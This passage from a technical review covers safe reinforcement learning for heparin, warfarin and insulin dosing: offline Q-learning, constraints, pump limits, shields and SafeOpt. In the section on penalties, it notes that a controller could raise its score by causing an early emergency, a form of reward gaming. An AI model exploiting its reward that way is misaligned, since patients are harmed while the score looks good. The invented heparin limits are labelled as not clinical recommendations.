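A model that predicts the reward will do so for any dose, whether or not anyone has tried it. For a very large bolus, it extrapolates from smaller boluses. Heparin is poorly suited to such extrapolation because its clearance slows as the dose rises.

Ordinary Q-learning makes the problem worse because it tends to pick overrated doses, including doses that no patient in that state received. Its update equation then carries the error back into the values of earlier decisions. A pump that learned by treating patients would eventually give an overrated dose, and the bad result would lower its estimate of that dose. In offline learning, the error can remain until the policy treats its first real patient.

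Sorting doses into bands gives some protection, because the policy can't select a dose beyond the recorded range. But the top band may cover doses from fairly high to the largest on record. The computer would learn the band's value mainly from its more common doses and then apply that value to the extreme ones too.

In *Development and Validation of Heparin Dosing Policies Using an Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lim, Park and Lee (2024) used batch-constrained Q-learning, which keeps the policy close to recorded practice. A network estimates how likely clinicians would be to give the patient each dose band. The policy discards any band less than 30% as likely as the most likely one, then picks the highest-valued band from the rest.

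Suppose clinicians treating a certain kind of patient choose four bands 50%, 30%, 14% and 6% of the time. With a threshold of 30%, the cut-off is 30% of 50%, or 15%, so the policy can choose only between the first two bands. A threshold of 100% would make the policy copy the clinicians' most common choice, and a threshold of zero would give ordinary Q-learning.

This constraint prevents wild extrapolation, but it also rules out some improvements. If the 14% band were the best treatment for these patients, the policy could not recommend it, even if the records showed good results. The policy would also reproduce any bad habit that nearly all clinicians share. A dose that is common among patients with similar records could still be dangerous for one who differs in some unrecorded way.

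Lim and colleagues trained their policy on MIMIC records of 1,911 admissions, holding back a fifth for testing. They used six dose bands, including one for no heparin, and the same reward formula as Nemati and colleagues. By reweighting, they estimated a total reward of 3.48 per course of treatment for their policy, compared with −2.47 for the clinicians. Three versions of Q-learning without the constraint scored between 0.12 and 1.58.

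An hour in range scores about two points more than an hour outside it, so the gap of 5.95 points equals roughly three extra hours in range over a course of 7 to 72 hours. If the extra hours came late in the course, the gap would equal somewhat more than three, because later rewards count for less.

The estimate may depend on very few patients. The method multiplies each patient's hourly weights together over the course of treatment, so a single clear mismatch can reduce that patient's influence to almost nothing. A policy that always gives one particular dose in each state might match the clinicians in 90% of hours. If those matches were independent, only about 0.6% of 48-hour courses would match throughout, or two or three of the roughly 382 admissions in the test set. Infusion rates often stay the same for hours, so real matches are not independent and the true number could be higher. Lim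 and colleagues show how much their results varied over five training runs, but this variation doesn't measure how much the results depend on which patients were in the test set.

Their policy also gave high doses more often than the clinicians did. Lim and colleagues call this "aggressive" and suggest adding constraints if necessary. Their reward hardly penalises a gross overdose more than a slight one, so a higher score does not necessarily mean safer treatment. They also left the aPTT out of the 16 measurements that the policy uses to choose a dose, although a nurse with a dosing chart would look at it first.

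Lim and Lee (2024), in *Omg-rl*, tried to infer a reward from clinicians' behaviour instead of writing one by hand. An inferred reward might capture concerns about bleeding that an aPTT formula leaves out, but it could also reward whatever clinicians habitually do, including their mistakes.

All of these studies that name a data source used data from the same Boston hospital, and only Lin and colleagues added another, so the studies confirm one another less than their number suggests. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) found that 15 of the 21 applications it reviewed used MIMIC. None of the 21 had yet been tested on new patients as they came in for treatment.

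### Fitting a model to each patient

Pharmacology can also help predict the effects of doses missing from the records. For heparin, He and Mintz start with equations for how the body clears the drug and how the aPTT responds, then estimate the values that best fit one patient. The equations allow for clearance that does not keep pace with the dose, which gives some basis for predicting the effect of a larger dose.

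A few noisy test results aren't enough to determine those values, so the method uses 10 or 20 scenarios, each a possible version of the patient. It weights each scenario by how well it fits the results so far. It then chooses the coming doses that minimise the expected loss, a penalty for a poor aPTT, across all the scenarios. After the next test, it updates the weights and chooses the doses again.

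The scenario method can be safer than relying on the single best estimate. Suppose a patient has a 60% chance of clearing heparin quickly and a 40% chance of clearing it slowly, and the target aPTT is 80 seconds. A high dose would give an aPTT of 80 if clearance is fast but 130 if it is slow, so the expected miss is 20 seconds. A lower dose would give 65 or 95, with an expected miss of 15 seconds. The single best estimate is fast clearance, which favours the high dose, but the scenario method leads to the lower dose because its expected miss is smaller.

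He and Mintz tested their approach on 25 simulated patients based on MIMIC records, with 240 hours of heparin treatment and an aPTT test every six hours. The best of nine versions kept the patients in range 87.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% for a weight-based hospital protocol. That version penalised any distance from the middle of the range, so it left a margin for error at both edges.

The simulated patients followed the same equations that the dosing method used. The researchers estimated each patient's values from the full records, added random noise to the test results and gave the noisy results to the method. The method therefore had to estimate each patient's values itself, but it was not tested on any patient whose body did not follow those equations. Failure under those conditions would have been a strong warning. Success shows that the calculations work when the model is right,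 but not how often that is the case.

He and Mintz also checked their model's predictions against real aPTT results, which is a harder test. The model correctly predicted whether a result would be below, within or above the range 65% of the time, more often than several regressions and neural networks. But it identified only 13% of the results above the range. Their figures imply that it predicted about 35% of these high results would be below the range, where a dosing method would normally add heparin. High results were rare in the data, so these errors hardly affected the model's overall accuracy.

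Another concern is that most patients' estimated clearance fell at the upper or lower limit the researchers set. This can happen when the true values lie outside those limits, or when the clearance estimate compensates for something missing from the equations.

The comparison with the hospital protocol also gave the new method an advantage. He and Mintz defined each patient's range as 1.5 to 2.5 times that patient's normal aPTT, which only their method estimated. For the one patient they show in detail, the protocol's target was too high. A much simpler rule, which used the estimated range but changed the dose by a fixed 200 units, kept that patient in range throughout. Some of the 32-point gap may therefore come from a more accurate target rather than better dose planning.

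For the first 72 hours, every patient received the doses in the hospital record, so none of the simulated methods chose the opening bolus. By then the methods had 12 test results to learn from. He and Mintz also capped the dose at 3,000 units an hour. The 87.7% figure therefore has little bearing on a pump that gives a large bolus to a patient it has no data on.

Other models learn to predict the aPTT directly from patient records. *Development and validation of a deep learning model to predict heparin response* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a model developed with data from 796 intensive-care patients with deep vein thrombosis (a clot in a deep vein) at a Beijing hospital. The model used information up to two hours before each aPTT test and had an average error of 1.9 seconds in patients held back from training.

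On 514 patients from MIMIC, the same version had an average error of 8.1 seconds, nearly the width of the Beijing hospital's therapeutic range of 35 to 45 seconds. The increase is an example of the effect of distribution shift, a difference between the patients or conditions a system learned from and those it is later applied to. The two hospitals may have used different laboratory methods, and the Boston patients received much higher infusion rates.

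A good forecast would not be enough to choose a dose. Clinicians often stop heparin when they see signs of an overdose, so a model trained on their records may forecast a falling aPTT that depends on their stepping in. If a pump kept infusing because of that forecast, the forecast could be wrong. The researchers also recorded every aPTT above 100 seconds as 100, so their model cannot learn to tell a moderate overdose from an extreme one. They present it as an aid for clinicians and suggest that it may reduce both clots and bleeding, but they leave testing whether patients do better to future studies.

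### What larger warfarin datasets add

Studies of warfarin can be much larger, because patients take the tablets for months or years. *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy* (Fülöp, Tóth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 14 studies covering about 122,400 patients. It concludes that reinforcement learning performed best, but the studies behind its main figures support a more modest claim.

One of those figures comes from *Optimizing warfarin dosing for patients with atrial fibrillation using machine learning* (Petch, Nelson and colleagues, 2024). Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots and strokes. The researchers used data on 28,232 patients from the warfarin groups of four large clinical trials, including 892,333 pairs of doses and INR results. They trained a batch-constrained policy on three of the trials and tested it on the fourth, which had 5,730 patients at 903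 centres in 44 countries. The policy only adjusted existing doses, so it could not produce the high first doses that caused overshoots in the warfarin simulation described earlier.

Petch and colleagues compared treatment centres as well as individual patients, and adjusted for differences between patients, centres and countries. Where dosing was 10% more consistent with the policy, patients spent 6.78 percentage points more time in range and had 11% fewer strokes, other clots in the circulation and major bleeds. The review reports both results but leaves out the comparison with simple rules, such as raising the dose by 10% when the INR is between 1.5 and 1.99.

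| For each 10% rise in consistent dosing | Learned policy | Simple rules |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time in range (95% interval) | 6.78 points (6.29 to 7.28) | 6.10 points (5.67 to 6.54) |
| Fewer strokes, clots and major bleeds | 11% | 10% |

Training on 22,502 patients therefore produced a policy only slightly better than rules that fit on a card. Adding information such as age, ethnicity and other medicines did not help, and the figure for time in range fell to 6.49 points. Petch and colleagues suspect that the larger model learned chance patterns that did not hold in the fourth trial. They also warn that comparing a learned policy only with clinicians' past decisions can make it look better than it is.

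The large dataset allowed a better check on cause and effect. Centres that dosed warfarin well might simply have given better care in general. If so, their patients on dabigatran, another anticoagulant, should also have had fewer complications. Petch and colleagues found no clear association in 9,467 such patients, with an estimated 4% reduction in complications and an interval from a 10% reduction to a 2% increase. This is evidence against better general care being the whole explanation. However, the interval overlaps with the one for warfarin, so better care could still explain part of the difference.

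The learned warfarin policy also recommended large dose changes more often than clinicians did when the INR was too low. It recommended a change of more than 20% in 63% of cases with an INR below 1.5, while clinicians raised the dose that much in 36%. The policy earned one point for each day the INR was in range and nothing for any other day, so its reward, like that of Lim and colleagues' heparin policy, did not distinguish a small overdose from a large one.

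The review's most striking result comes from a study of patients after heart valve surgery, *Optimizing the dynamic treatment regime of in-hospital warfarin anticoagulation* (Zeng, Shao and colleagues, 2022). Fülöp and colleagues report an "excellent responder" rate of 80.8% for the algorithm and 41.6% for clinicians. They do not list the study among those that put an algorithm into use, so it appears to compare an estimate for the algorithm with results that clinicians actually achieved, with all the difficulties of judging a policy from records.

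Accurate predictions do not always carry over to new hospitals. In one study in the review, a model's average error was 1.0 mg a day, against 1.3 mg for doctors, but both had an error of 1.8 mg on outside data. A larger project did better. According to *Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs*, a system built with data from 19,719 hospital patients predicted the next day's INR correctly 84.0% of the time at an outside hospital, compared with 81.9% for medical experts. This small advantage in forecasting does not show whether following the system's dose recommendations would help patients.

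The few attempts to use such models in practice have been small or inconclusive. *Evaluation of Machine Learning Approaches for Predicting Warfarin Discharge Dose* (Dryden, Song and colleagues, 2023) describes a model developed for heart surgery patients at a Toronto hospital. Fülöp and colleagues report that 11 of 18 patients left hospital with an INR in range after the model came into use, compared with 305 of 641 before. With only 18 patients, the improvement could easily be due to chance. Only three of the 14 studies in the review reported any safety outcomes, and none was large enough to detect a difference in major bleeding.

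## Limits that block a dangerous dose before delivery

Separate software can check a dose before any drug reaches the patient, regardless of how the pump chose it. The simplest check compares the dose with a fixed limit, and a more elaborate one forecasts its effect. Designers can also penalise dangerous doses during training so that the policy seldom proposes them, but training alone does not block the ones it still proposes.

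Most research on these limits concerns insulin. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, which can lead to seizures, coma or death. Too little leaves glucose high, which damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years. Insulin is easier to control than heparin in one respect, because a sensor under the skin can measure glucose every few minutes, whereas aPTT results arrive hours apart.

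### Fixed limits

Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning*, describe a method for people who inject a long-acting basal dose at night and a fast-acting bolus at each meal. The method learns how one patient responds and updates its model after every decision. Three fixed limits apply to its doses:

- A bolus cannot exceed 20 units, and a basal dose cannot exceed 30.
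- A dose cannot differ by more than 3 units from the previous dose for the same meal, or from the previous basal dose.
- A bolus must allow for insulin on board, meaning insulin from earlier doses that is still acting.

The printed formula for the second limit sets both the smallest and largest permitted change at 3 units. The paper's examples include changes of 1 or 2 units, so 3 must be the maximum.

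The 20-unit cap is the same for everyone, so it would let a patient who normally takes 5 units at breakfast receive four times that amount. The limit on change holds the next breakfast dose to 8 units. But if the method kept wrongly raising the dose, it could then give 11, 14 and 17 units, and reach 20 on the fifth day. The limit on change therefore delays the larger doses, which helps only if the method or a person detects the falling glucose and reacts.

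A standard bolus calculator adds the insulin needed for a meal to the insulin needed to correct a high glucose level, then subtracts the insulin still active from earlier doses, known as insulin on board. If the meal needs 6 units, correcting a high reading takes 2 and the patient has 3 units on board, the calculator recommends 5.

Cai and colleagues also constrain the model that predicts glucose. With only a few days of data, a model can wrongly learn that insulin raises glucose, perhaps because patients take more insulin with larger meals. They therefore accept only models in which more insulin lowers the predicted glucose and more carbohydrate raises it. On hospital records, almost all of the constrained model's predictions followed these rules. Without the constraint, only 67.8% did for patients with type 1 diabetes and 59.4% for patients with type 2. In several examples, the unconstrained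 model would have moved the dose in the wrong direction.

A heparin pump could have an equivalent rule that more heparin must lengthen the predicted aPTT. This would rule out a model that predicted a shorter aPTT with more heparin, but it would still allow a dangerous model that predicted only one extra second of aPTT for an extra 10,000 units.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on 10 virtual adults in a simulator. Glucose was in range for a median of 90.1% of the time, compared with 85.9% under the standard calculator, and neither method caused hypoglycaemia at the normal basal rate. The researchers also calculated doses from the records of 95 hospital patients but did not administer them. The calculated meal boluses were within 20% of the clinician's choice in 65.1% of cases for type 1 patients and 73.2% for type 2 patients. This agreement makes the doses plausible, but it doesn't show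 how often the fixed limits took effect or whether they prevented harm.

A limit on the total over a period covers the case in which many acceptable doses add up. Reenberg, Ritschel and colleagues (2022), in *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control and System Identification for a Dual-hormone Artificial Pancreas*, describe a system that decides every five minutes whether to give insulin or glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. Before each insulin bolus, it calculates the most it could justify for the last meal and the current glucose level:

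largest bolus now = meal allowance + correction allowance − boluses in the previous 11 intervals

The insulin limit covers a one-hour window, made up of the current interval and the 11 before it, that moves forward with each decision. A similar two-hour window limits glucagon to 300 micrograms. Announcing a meal weakens the insulin limit by resetting the count of past boluses to zero, so a user who entered the same meal twice could receive a second full allowance.

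Reenberg and colleagues also specified what the pump does if the software can't calculate a dose. It gives no bolus and returns to the patient's preset basal rate, or stops insulin altogether if glucose is at or below 8 mmol/L (144 mg/dL). Stopping is less safe for heparin because the patient may form a clot, so a heparin pump would need to return to the hospital's standard protocol and alert a nurse.

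### What hospital pumps show about fixed limits

Many hospital infusion pumps already check doses that nurses enter. A soft limit produces a warning that the nurse can override, while a hard limit blocks the infusion until the nurse changes the settings or leaves the checking software. Some pumps also warn about a large change from the current rate.

*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions given at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. Staff overrode 92.9% of soft-limit warnings and 97.8% of rate-change warnings. Hard limits produced far fewer alerts but accounted for 68% of the cases in which staff reprogrammed the pump. That high share is partly a matter of definition, because staff cannot simply dismiss a hard limit. The data don't show how many of the blocked settings would have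 harmed a patient. The researchers all work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps.

*Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019), an independent study, examined three years of records from one neonatal intensive care unit. Hard maximums stopped 160 attempts to exceed them, some at up to 29 times the limit. The researchers reviewed 20 of these attempts and judged 15 to be real discrepancies. In the other five, nurses seemed to be running the pump fast to fill its tubing. Staff overrode 79% of warnings about soft maximums, and 13% of infusions ran in a basic mode without dose limits.

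For a learning pump, these figures support hard limits on any dose that could cause serious harm. With a soft limit, a busy nurse would have to decide whether to approve an experimental dose, and would probably be used to dismissing such warnings. The hard limits should also be kept outside the learning software, so that no policy update can change them.

Hospitals can test limits before relying on them. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* describes a trial of neonatal pump limits on two imaginary patients. The test cases included infusion rates 2, 5 and 10 times too high and mix-ups between drugs. Designers of a heparin pump could run the same kind of test with sequences of doses as well as single doses.

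### Limits for a heparin pump

The values below are invented for an 80 kg patient on a general ward, to show how the limits interact. They are not clinical recommendations. For each limit, the last column gives an overdose that it would miss if it were the pump's only limit.

| Limit | Invented value | Overdose it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single bolus | 6,400 units | 6,400 units every hour |
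| Largest increase in infusion rate | 20% an hour | Six increases in a row, which triple the rate |
| Shortest time between boluses | 6 hours | One bolus of 20,000 units |
| Total heparin in any six hours | 16,000 units | All 16,000 units at once |
| Estimated heparin on board | 8,000 units | A build-up in a patient who clears heparin more slowly than the pump assumes |
| Suspension | aPTT above 120 seconds, or no result for 8 hours | Any overdose before the first test |

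The largest-bolus limit is badly inadequate on its own because repeated boluses can add up to an overdose. Suppose the pump gives 6,400 units of heparin every hour to a patient whose heparin half-life is two hours. Each bolus is the standard size for this patient, but about 71% of the heparin in the body remains when the next one arrives. Just after the sixth bolus, five hours into treatment, about 19,100 units remain from the boluses alone. That is close to the effect of a single 20,000-unit bolus, and the first scheduled aPTT test is still an hour away.

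Limits on the rate of change have the same weakness. An infusion that starts at 1,440 units an hour and rises by 20% every hour reaches about 4,300 units an hour after six increases, even though no single increase looks alarming.

The limit on the six-hour total would stop the hourly boluses at the third one but still allow the standard protocol, which delivers 15,040 units in the first six hours. The total must include the infusion, any boluses that nurses give by hand and any heparin given before the pump started. It also needs a moving window. If the count restarted at noon, the pump could give a full allowance just before noon and another just after.

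The limit on heparin on board would act sooner. If the pump assumes a one-hour half-life, it estimates that about 4,240 units, including heparin from the infusion, remain an hour after the first bolus. A second bolus of 6,400 units would raise the estimate to about 10,640, so the pump would block the dose.

That protection depends on the assumed half-life. Two hours after a standard bolus, the same pump would estimate 3,158 units on board and allow a further 4,842. In a patient with a two-hour half-life, the true amount would be 5,277 units, so the extra bolus would bring it to 10,119, about a quarter over the limit. A cautious designer would assume slow clearance until a patient's own results showed otherwise, although this would undertreat some patients who clear heparin quickly.

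No single set of limits would suit every ward. These limits would block the 400 units per kilogram that a surgical team may need for open-heart surgery. An optimiser may repeatedly test the edge of its permitted range, so the largest permitted bolus should be one that clinicians would accept as an ordinary dose, unless the pump has a safe way to widen its limits as evidence accumulates.

### Penalties during training

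Designers can instead try to teach the policy to avoid dangerous treatments. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) did this in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* with the AI Clinician, a policy for treating sepsis (a severe infection with organ failure). It had learned from intensive-care records to recommend fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Its original reward depended on whether the patient was alive 90 days after admission.

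The researchers worked with clinicians to define four hazards, two of undertreatment and two of overtreatment. Pressures are in millimetres of mercury. Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

| Patient | Hazardous treatment | Share of these cases in which clinicians gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 53.7% |
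| Mean arterial pressure above 95 | More than 0.65 micrograms of vasopressor per kilogram per minute | 2.5% |
| Mean arterial pressure at most 55 and central venous pressure at most 5 | No fluid | 53.8% |
| Mean arterial pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15 and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 37.4% |

They subtracted 30 points whenever the records contained one of these combinations, then trained the policy again. They set the penalty by trial and error. Because it depended on the patient's condition and the treatment, the policy could learn from it without anyone first being harmed.

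Across 984,269 decision points, clinicians made a hazardous choice 21,489 times. The original AI Clinician would have done so 20,079 times and the retrained version 18,929 times. The penalty removed only about 6% of the original policy's hazardous choices, while a hard rule against the four combinations would have removed all of them.

A hard rule would also have blocked some justified treatment. Doctors may deliberately keep blood pressure high after certain kinds of bleeding around the brain, for example, and the records probably included some dying patients whose doctors chose not to treat their low blood pressure. Festor and colleagues measured how often a policy broke four rules. They didn't assess whether patients would have done better under the retrained policy.

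A penalty is weak protection because the policy can trade it against other rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that loses 100 points for a collision. The policy may still cause a collision if the expected gain from other rewards is larger than the penalty, or if it predicts the result of an action incorrectly.

The same could happen with heparin. Suppose a major bleed incurs a 30-point penalty and a large bolus earns an extra 0.5 points by bringing the aPTT into range sooner. If the policy estimates that the bolus adds 1 percentage point to the risk of a bleed, the expected penalty is 0.3 points, so the policy gives the bolus. If the true added risk is 5 percentage points, the expected penalty is 1.5 points and the policy should not have given it. The policy is most likely to make this mistake with doses it has rarely tried, and a larger penalty doesn't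 help if the estimated risk is close to zero.

Penalties can also encourage dangerous doses. In the simulations Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025) used for *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*, treatment ended when the patient reached an emergency, so a controller that lost points at every step could improve its score by causing one early. They therefore used rewards between 0 and 1, which they halved when glucose was outside the target range and set to zero below 50 mg/dL.

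The researchers supplemented the reward with a separate module that multiplies each proposed insulin dose by a factor based on the time of day and the last two glucose readings, and stops insulin when glucose is below 80 mg/dL. But the factor can also increase a dose. If glucose rises from 205 to 225 mg/dL during the day, the formula multiplies the dose by about 2.4, without accounting for insulin still active from earlier doses. The controller did well on 30 virtual patients, with a median of 0.75% of the time below 70 mg/dL and no severe hypoglycaemia. A heparin pump's safety check would be easier to trust if it could only lower a dose or refer it to a person.

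### Limits on average cost

Another way to train a policy is to keep dangerous outcomes out of the reward and count them separately as a cost. This is the idea behind the constrained Markov decision process, the usual mathematical framework for safe reinforcement learning. The computer looks for a policy that solves this problem:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

Here sₜ is the patient's state at step t and aₜ is the dose. R is the reward, C is the cost and γ is the discount factor, as in Q-learning. Σ sums over all the steps in a course of treatment, and E averages over many courses. The designers choose d, the highest average cost they will accept.

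One common training method maximises the reward minus λ times the cost, raising λ when the policy's measured cost is above the limit d and lowering it when the cost is below d. This avoids having to set the size of the penalty by trial and error, but λ rises only after the policy has already exceeded the limit.

The formula limits an average, so it does not protect each patient. Suppose that every hour with an aPTT above 120 seconds has a cost of 1, that later hours count in full and that the limit d is one hour per patient. Among 100 patients, a policy could keep 95 below 120 seconds throughout and leave the other five above it for 20 hours each. The average is one hour, so the policy meets the limit. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) also notes that the framework does not prohibit individual violations, using the example of an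 industrial process that must not overheat.

Designers can set stricter limits. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) distinguishes between a limit on average cost, a rule that must hold at every step, and a chance constraint, which requires a whole course of treatment to stay safe with a set probability, such as 99%. The policy in the example would fail a 99% chance constraint because five patients in 100 had an unsafe aPTT.

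*SB-TRPO* (2025) requires the average penalty for safety violations to be zero. Since a penalty can't be negative, the average can be zero only if the policy never causes a violation. But the paper applies this standard to the finished policy and assumes that any violations during training happen in a simulator or another controlled setting.

That assumption matters for a pump that learns on patients because these methods need a lot of training. Zhao and colleagues needed more than 4,000 simulated days to train a controller for one patient. They note that this could take over a decade with a real patient, and that treatment would fail frequently during that time. A constraint that holds only at the end of training would not help patients treated before then.

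### Shields and unfamiliar patients

A policy can also meet its safety constraint in training and then fail on different patients. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested eight constrained training algorithms on simulated diabetes. For each combination of diabetes type and age group, they trained a policy on one virtual patient for 5 million five-minute steps, or nearly 48 simulated years, then tested it for seven days on nine other virtual patients.

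Seven of the eight algorithms kept glucose in range more than 80% of the time on the training patients, but none did so on the new patients. Their time in range fell by 8.4 to 12.7 percentage points, and their scores on an index of dangerous glucose levels also worsened. The eighth algorithm kept glucose in range only about 37% of the time, even on its training patients.

Throughout, the simulator rejected any bolus within 60 minutes of the last one or when glucose was below 70 mg/dL, and it allowed at most eight boluses a day. The daily count restarted at midnight, so a policy could in principle give 16 boluses in about 15 hours. The limits did not prevent the loss of control, perhaps because none of them accounted for how strongly a particular patient responds to insulin.

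Part of the loss may also arise because the training patients, who were number 1 in each age group, are easier to treat than the others. Zhao and colleagues trained a separate controller for each patient in the same virtual collection. In their results, time in range averages 92.1% for the three patients numbered 1 and 85.7% for the other 27. They had developed their method on one of those three, which may exaggerate the difference, and they studied only type 1 diabetes. Training on a single patient is also a severe test, since a manufacturer would probably use many.

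To recover the lost safety, Kwon and colleagues added a shield, a check on the policy's proposals during treatment. The policy assigns a probability to each combination of bolus and meal. The shield takes the most likely boluses, pairs them with every meal size and forecasts glucose after each combination. If a forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises too high, the shield lowers that combination's probability. The forecasting model adjusts to each patient's recent data, but the policy itself does not change.

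The paper reports gains of 13 to 14 points in time in range for strong algorithms. Those gains come from patients with type 2 diabetes who use a pump. The gains elsewhere were smaller:

| Gain in time in range (percentage points) | PPO-Lag | CPO | Average of all eight algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, with pump | 8.1 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Type 2, with pump | 14.2 | 13.5 | 7.8 |
| Type 2, without pump | 4.5 | 5.2 | 4.4 |

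The constrained training algorithms include PPO-Lag and CPO. The average gain for type 1 patients is 6.08 points in the paper's text, but the eight results in its table average 4.5.

The researchers also tried a simpler shield with fixed rules. It blocked insulin when glucose was below 100 mg/dL and falling, forced the patient to eat below 70, and required a correction bolus above 250 if less than 2 units were on board. These are the results for CPO in type 1 diabetes:

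| | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events | Time in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 12.4% | 0.3% | 81.7% |
| Fixed rules | 1.8% | 7.1% | 82.7% |
| Forecasts | 5.5% | 0.2% | 86.9% |

Kwon and colleagues present the forecasting shield as better than the fixed rules, and it usually achieves more time in range and lower overall risk. In type 1 diabetes, however, the fixed rules allowed fewer low-glucose events with all eight algorithms, so a designer who cared most about preventing overdoses might prefer them. The choice is harder for heparin, because patients whom the rules undertreat could have a clot within days, whereas moderately high glucose does most of its damage over years.

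### Gaps in the forecasting shield

The shield makes risky doses less likely but never impossible. It subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the logarithm of a flagged action's probability, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a policy gives a dangerous bolus a probability of 90% and a safe one 10%. Subtracting 5 cuts the dangerous bolus to about 6%. If the policy instead gave the dangerous bolus 99.9%, subtracting 5 would cut it only to 87%, while subtracting 15 would cut it to 0.03%.

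The researchers chose the size of the subtraction for each algorithm based on performance on validation data. A very confident policy is therefore hard to overrule with the smallest setting, even though it may be unsafe for an unfamiliar patient.

If the shield flags every combination it checks, it applies the same subtraction to all of them, so their relative probabilities stay the same. Any probability they lose goes to unchecked boluses, whose effects the shield has not forecast. A heparin pump should give blocked doses a probability of exactly zero and return to the standard protocol if no dose passes.

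The shield also stops checking forecasts when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL. In that range, small errors in the readings made it overreact, for example by repeatedly telling the patient to eat. Kwon and colleagues therefore let the original policy take over until glucose returns to 80 or falls below 60. Below 60, an emergency rule blocks insulin and calls for carbohydrate.

This leaves the patient without a forecast close to the danger it is meant to prevent. The simulator's own ban on boluses below 70 mg/dL covers half of the gap, but a device without that ban would depend on the policy even after hypoglycaemia had begun. Zhao and colleagues' module is safer because it stops insulin below 80 mg/dL. A heparin pump could similarly block all boluses when the aPTT is just above the therapeutic range, where noisy measurements might make forecasts switch between safe and unsafe. In that range,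 it could adjust the infusion by the hospital's chart.

Even when the shield checks a dose, its protection depends on how accurate its forecasts are. Kwon and colleagues prove that if a forecast is unlikely to overestimate glucose by more than a given margin, a dose is equally unlikely to cause hypoglycaemia when its forecast is above the hypoglycaemia threshold by at least that margin. They set the threshold at 70 mg/dL and require forecasts of at least 80 mg/dL, so the margin is 10 mg/dL.

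The 10 mg/dL margin is roughly twice the typical error in the main test of the forecasts. On unseen test data, however, the average error for type 1 patients was about 13 mg/dL in adults, 16 in adolescents and 30 in children. Some of those errors were presumably underestimates, which make the shield more cautious about low glucose, but the margin still looks too small for children. The proof also applies to each decision separately. With 288 decisions a day, a 1% chance of failure at each one would allow almost three failures a day on average.

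### Setting the margin from past errors

A designer can set the margin by measuring how wrong earlier forecasts were, a technique called conformal prediction. If 95% of past forecasts overestimated glucose by no more than 15 mg/dL, the device subtracts 15 from each new forecast before deciding whether a dose is safe. A forecast of 82 becomes 67, which is too low, so the device blocks the dose.

In *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation*, Liu, Zhang and Zhou (2025) built an insulin controller that checks each dose before delivering it. Every three minutes, a policy that learned by Thompson sampling proposes a bolus of between 0 and 3 units. The check forecasts glucose over the next 30 minutes and requires both its level and its rate of fall to stay within limits. If the proposed dose fails, the software searches for the largest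 smaller dose that passes, and gives nothing if it finds none. Unlike Kwon and colleagues' shield, this check can block a dose completely.

It also has a gap, but at the opposite end of the glucose range. The controller skips the forecast when glucose is high and rising, which is when a large dose is most likely. Only fixed limits then apply, including a cap on insulin on board and a lower cap late at night. The cap on insulin on board is essential because a series of 3-unit boluses could otherwise add up quickly. A 30-minute forecast would miss much of their combined effect, since insulin keeps working for hours.

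In simulated adults, the controller kept glucose in range 83.75% of the time on average, although the figure in the paper's abstract is 87.9%. Glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 8.83% of the time, or about two hours a day. That is considerably better than the 21.76% under a conventional controller, but it is a lot of hypoglycaemia for a system with a check designed to prevent it. The controller had also stopped exploring before the test began, so the test didn't measure how well the check would contain exploratory doses.

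Conformal prediction assumes that future errors will resemble past ones. A heparin pump that had given only boluses near 80 units per kilogram would set its margin from the errors at those doses. Its forecast for a proposed bolus of 250 units per kilogram, which the body clears more slowly, could be wrong by far more than that margin. The pump would also need to forecast about six hours ahead, until the next aPTT. A shield that relied on forecasts like those of He and Mintz's model, which missed most high aPTT results, would let most overdoses through, so the pump would have to rely mainly on fixed limits on total heparin and heparin on board.

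## Extending the range of permitted doses step by step

A fixed dose limit doesn't change, even if hundreds of results suggest that a slightly higher dose is safe. Safe Bayesian optimisation adjusts the limit as results come in. It starts with doses that clinicians already know to be safe, and permits a new dose only if results at nearby doses indicate that it is very unlikely to breach the safety threshold. The method relies on assumptions about how sharply a drug's effect can change with the dose, and heparin may not satisfy them.

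### How SafeOpt permits a new dose

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the best-known method of this kind. Before the first trial, users supply a list of candidate doses, a safety threshold, at least one safe starting dose and a Lipschitz constant, which is the most that the safety measure can change per unit change in dose. A Gaussian process then predicts the safety measure at every dose, with lower and upper bounds on each prediction.

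In the original version, high values are good, so the measure must stay above the threshold. After each result, SafeOpt recalculates the safe set:

Sₜ = all doses x′ for which ℓₜ(x) − L × d(x, x′) ≥ h for at least one dose x in Sₜ₋₁

Sₜ is the safe set at trial t, and ℓₜ(x) is the lower bound on the value at a dose x already in the set. L is the Lipschitz constant, d(x, x′) is the distance from x to a new dose x′, and h is the threshold. The formula subtracts the largest possible change between the two doses from the worst plausible value at x. If the result is at least h, x′ is added to the set.

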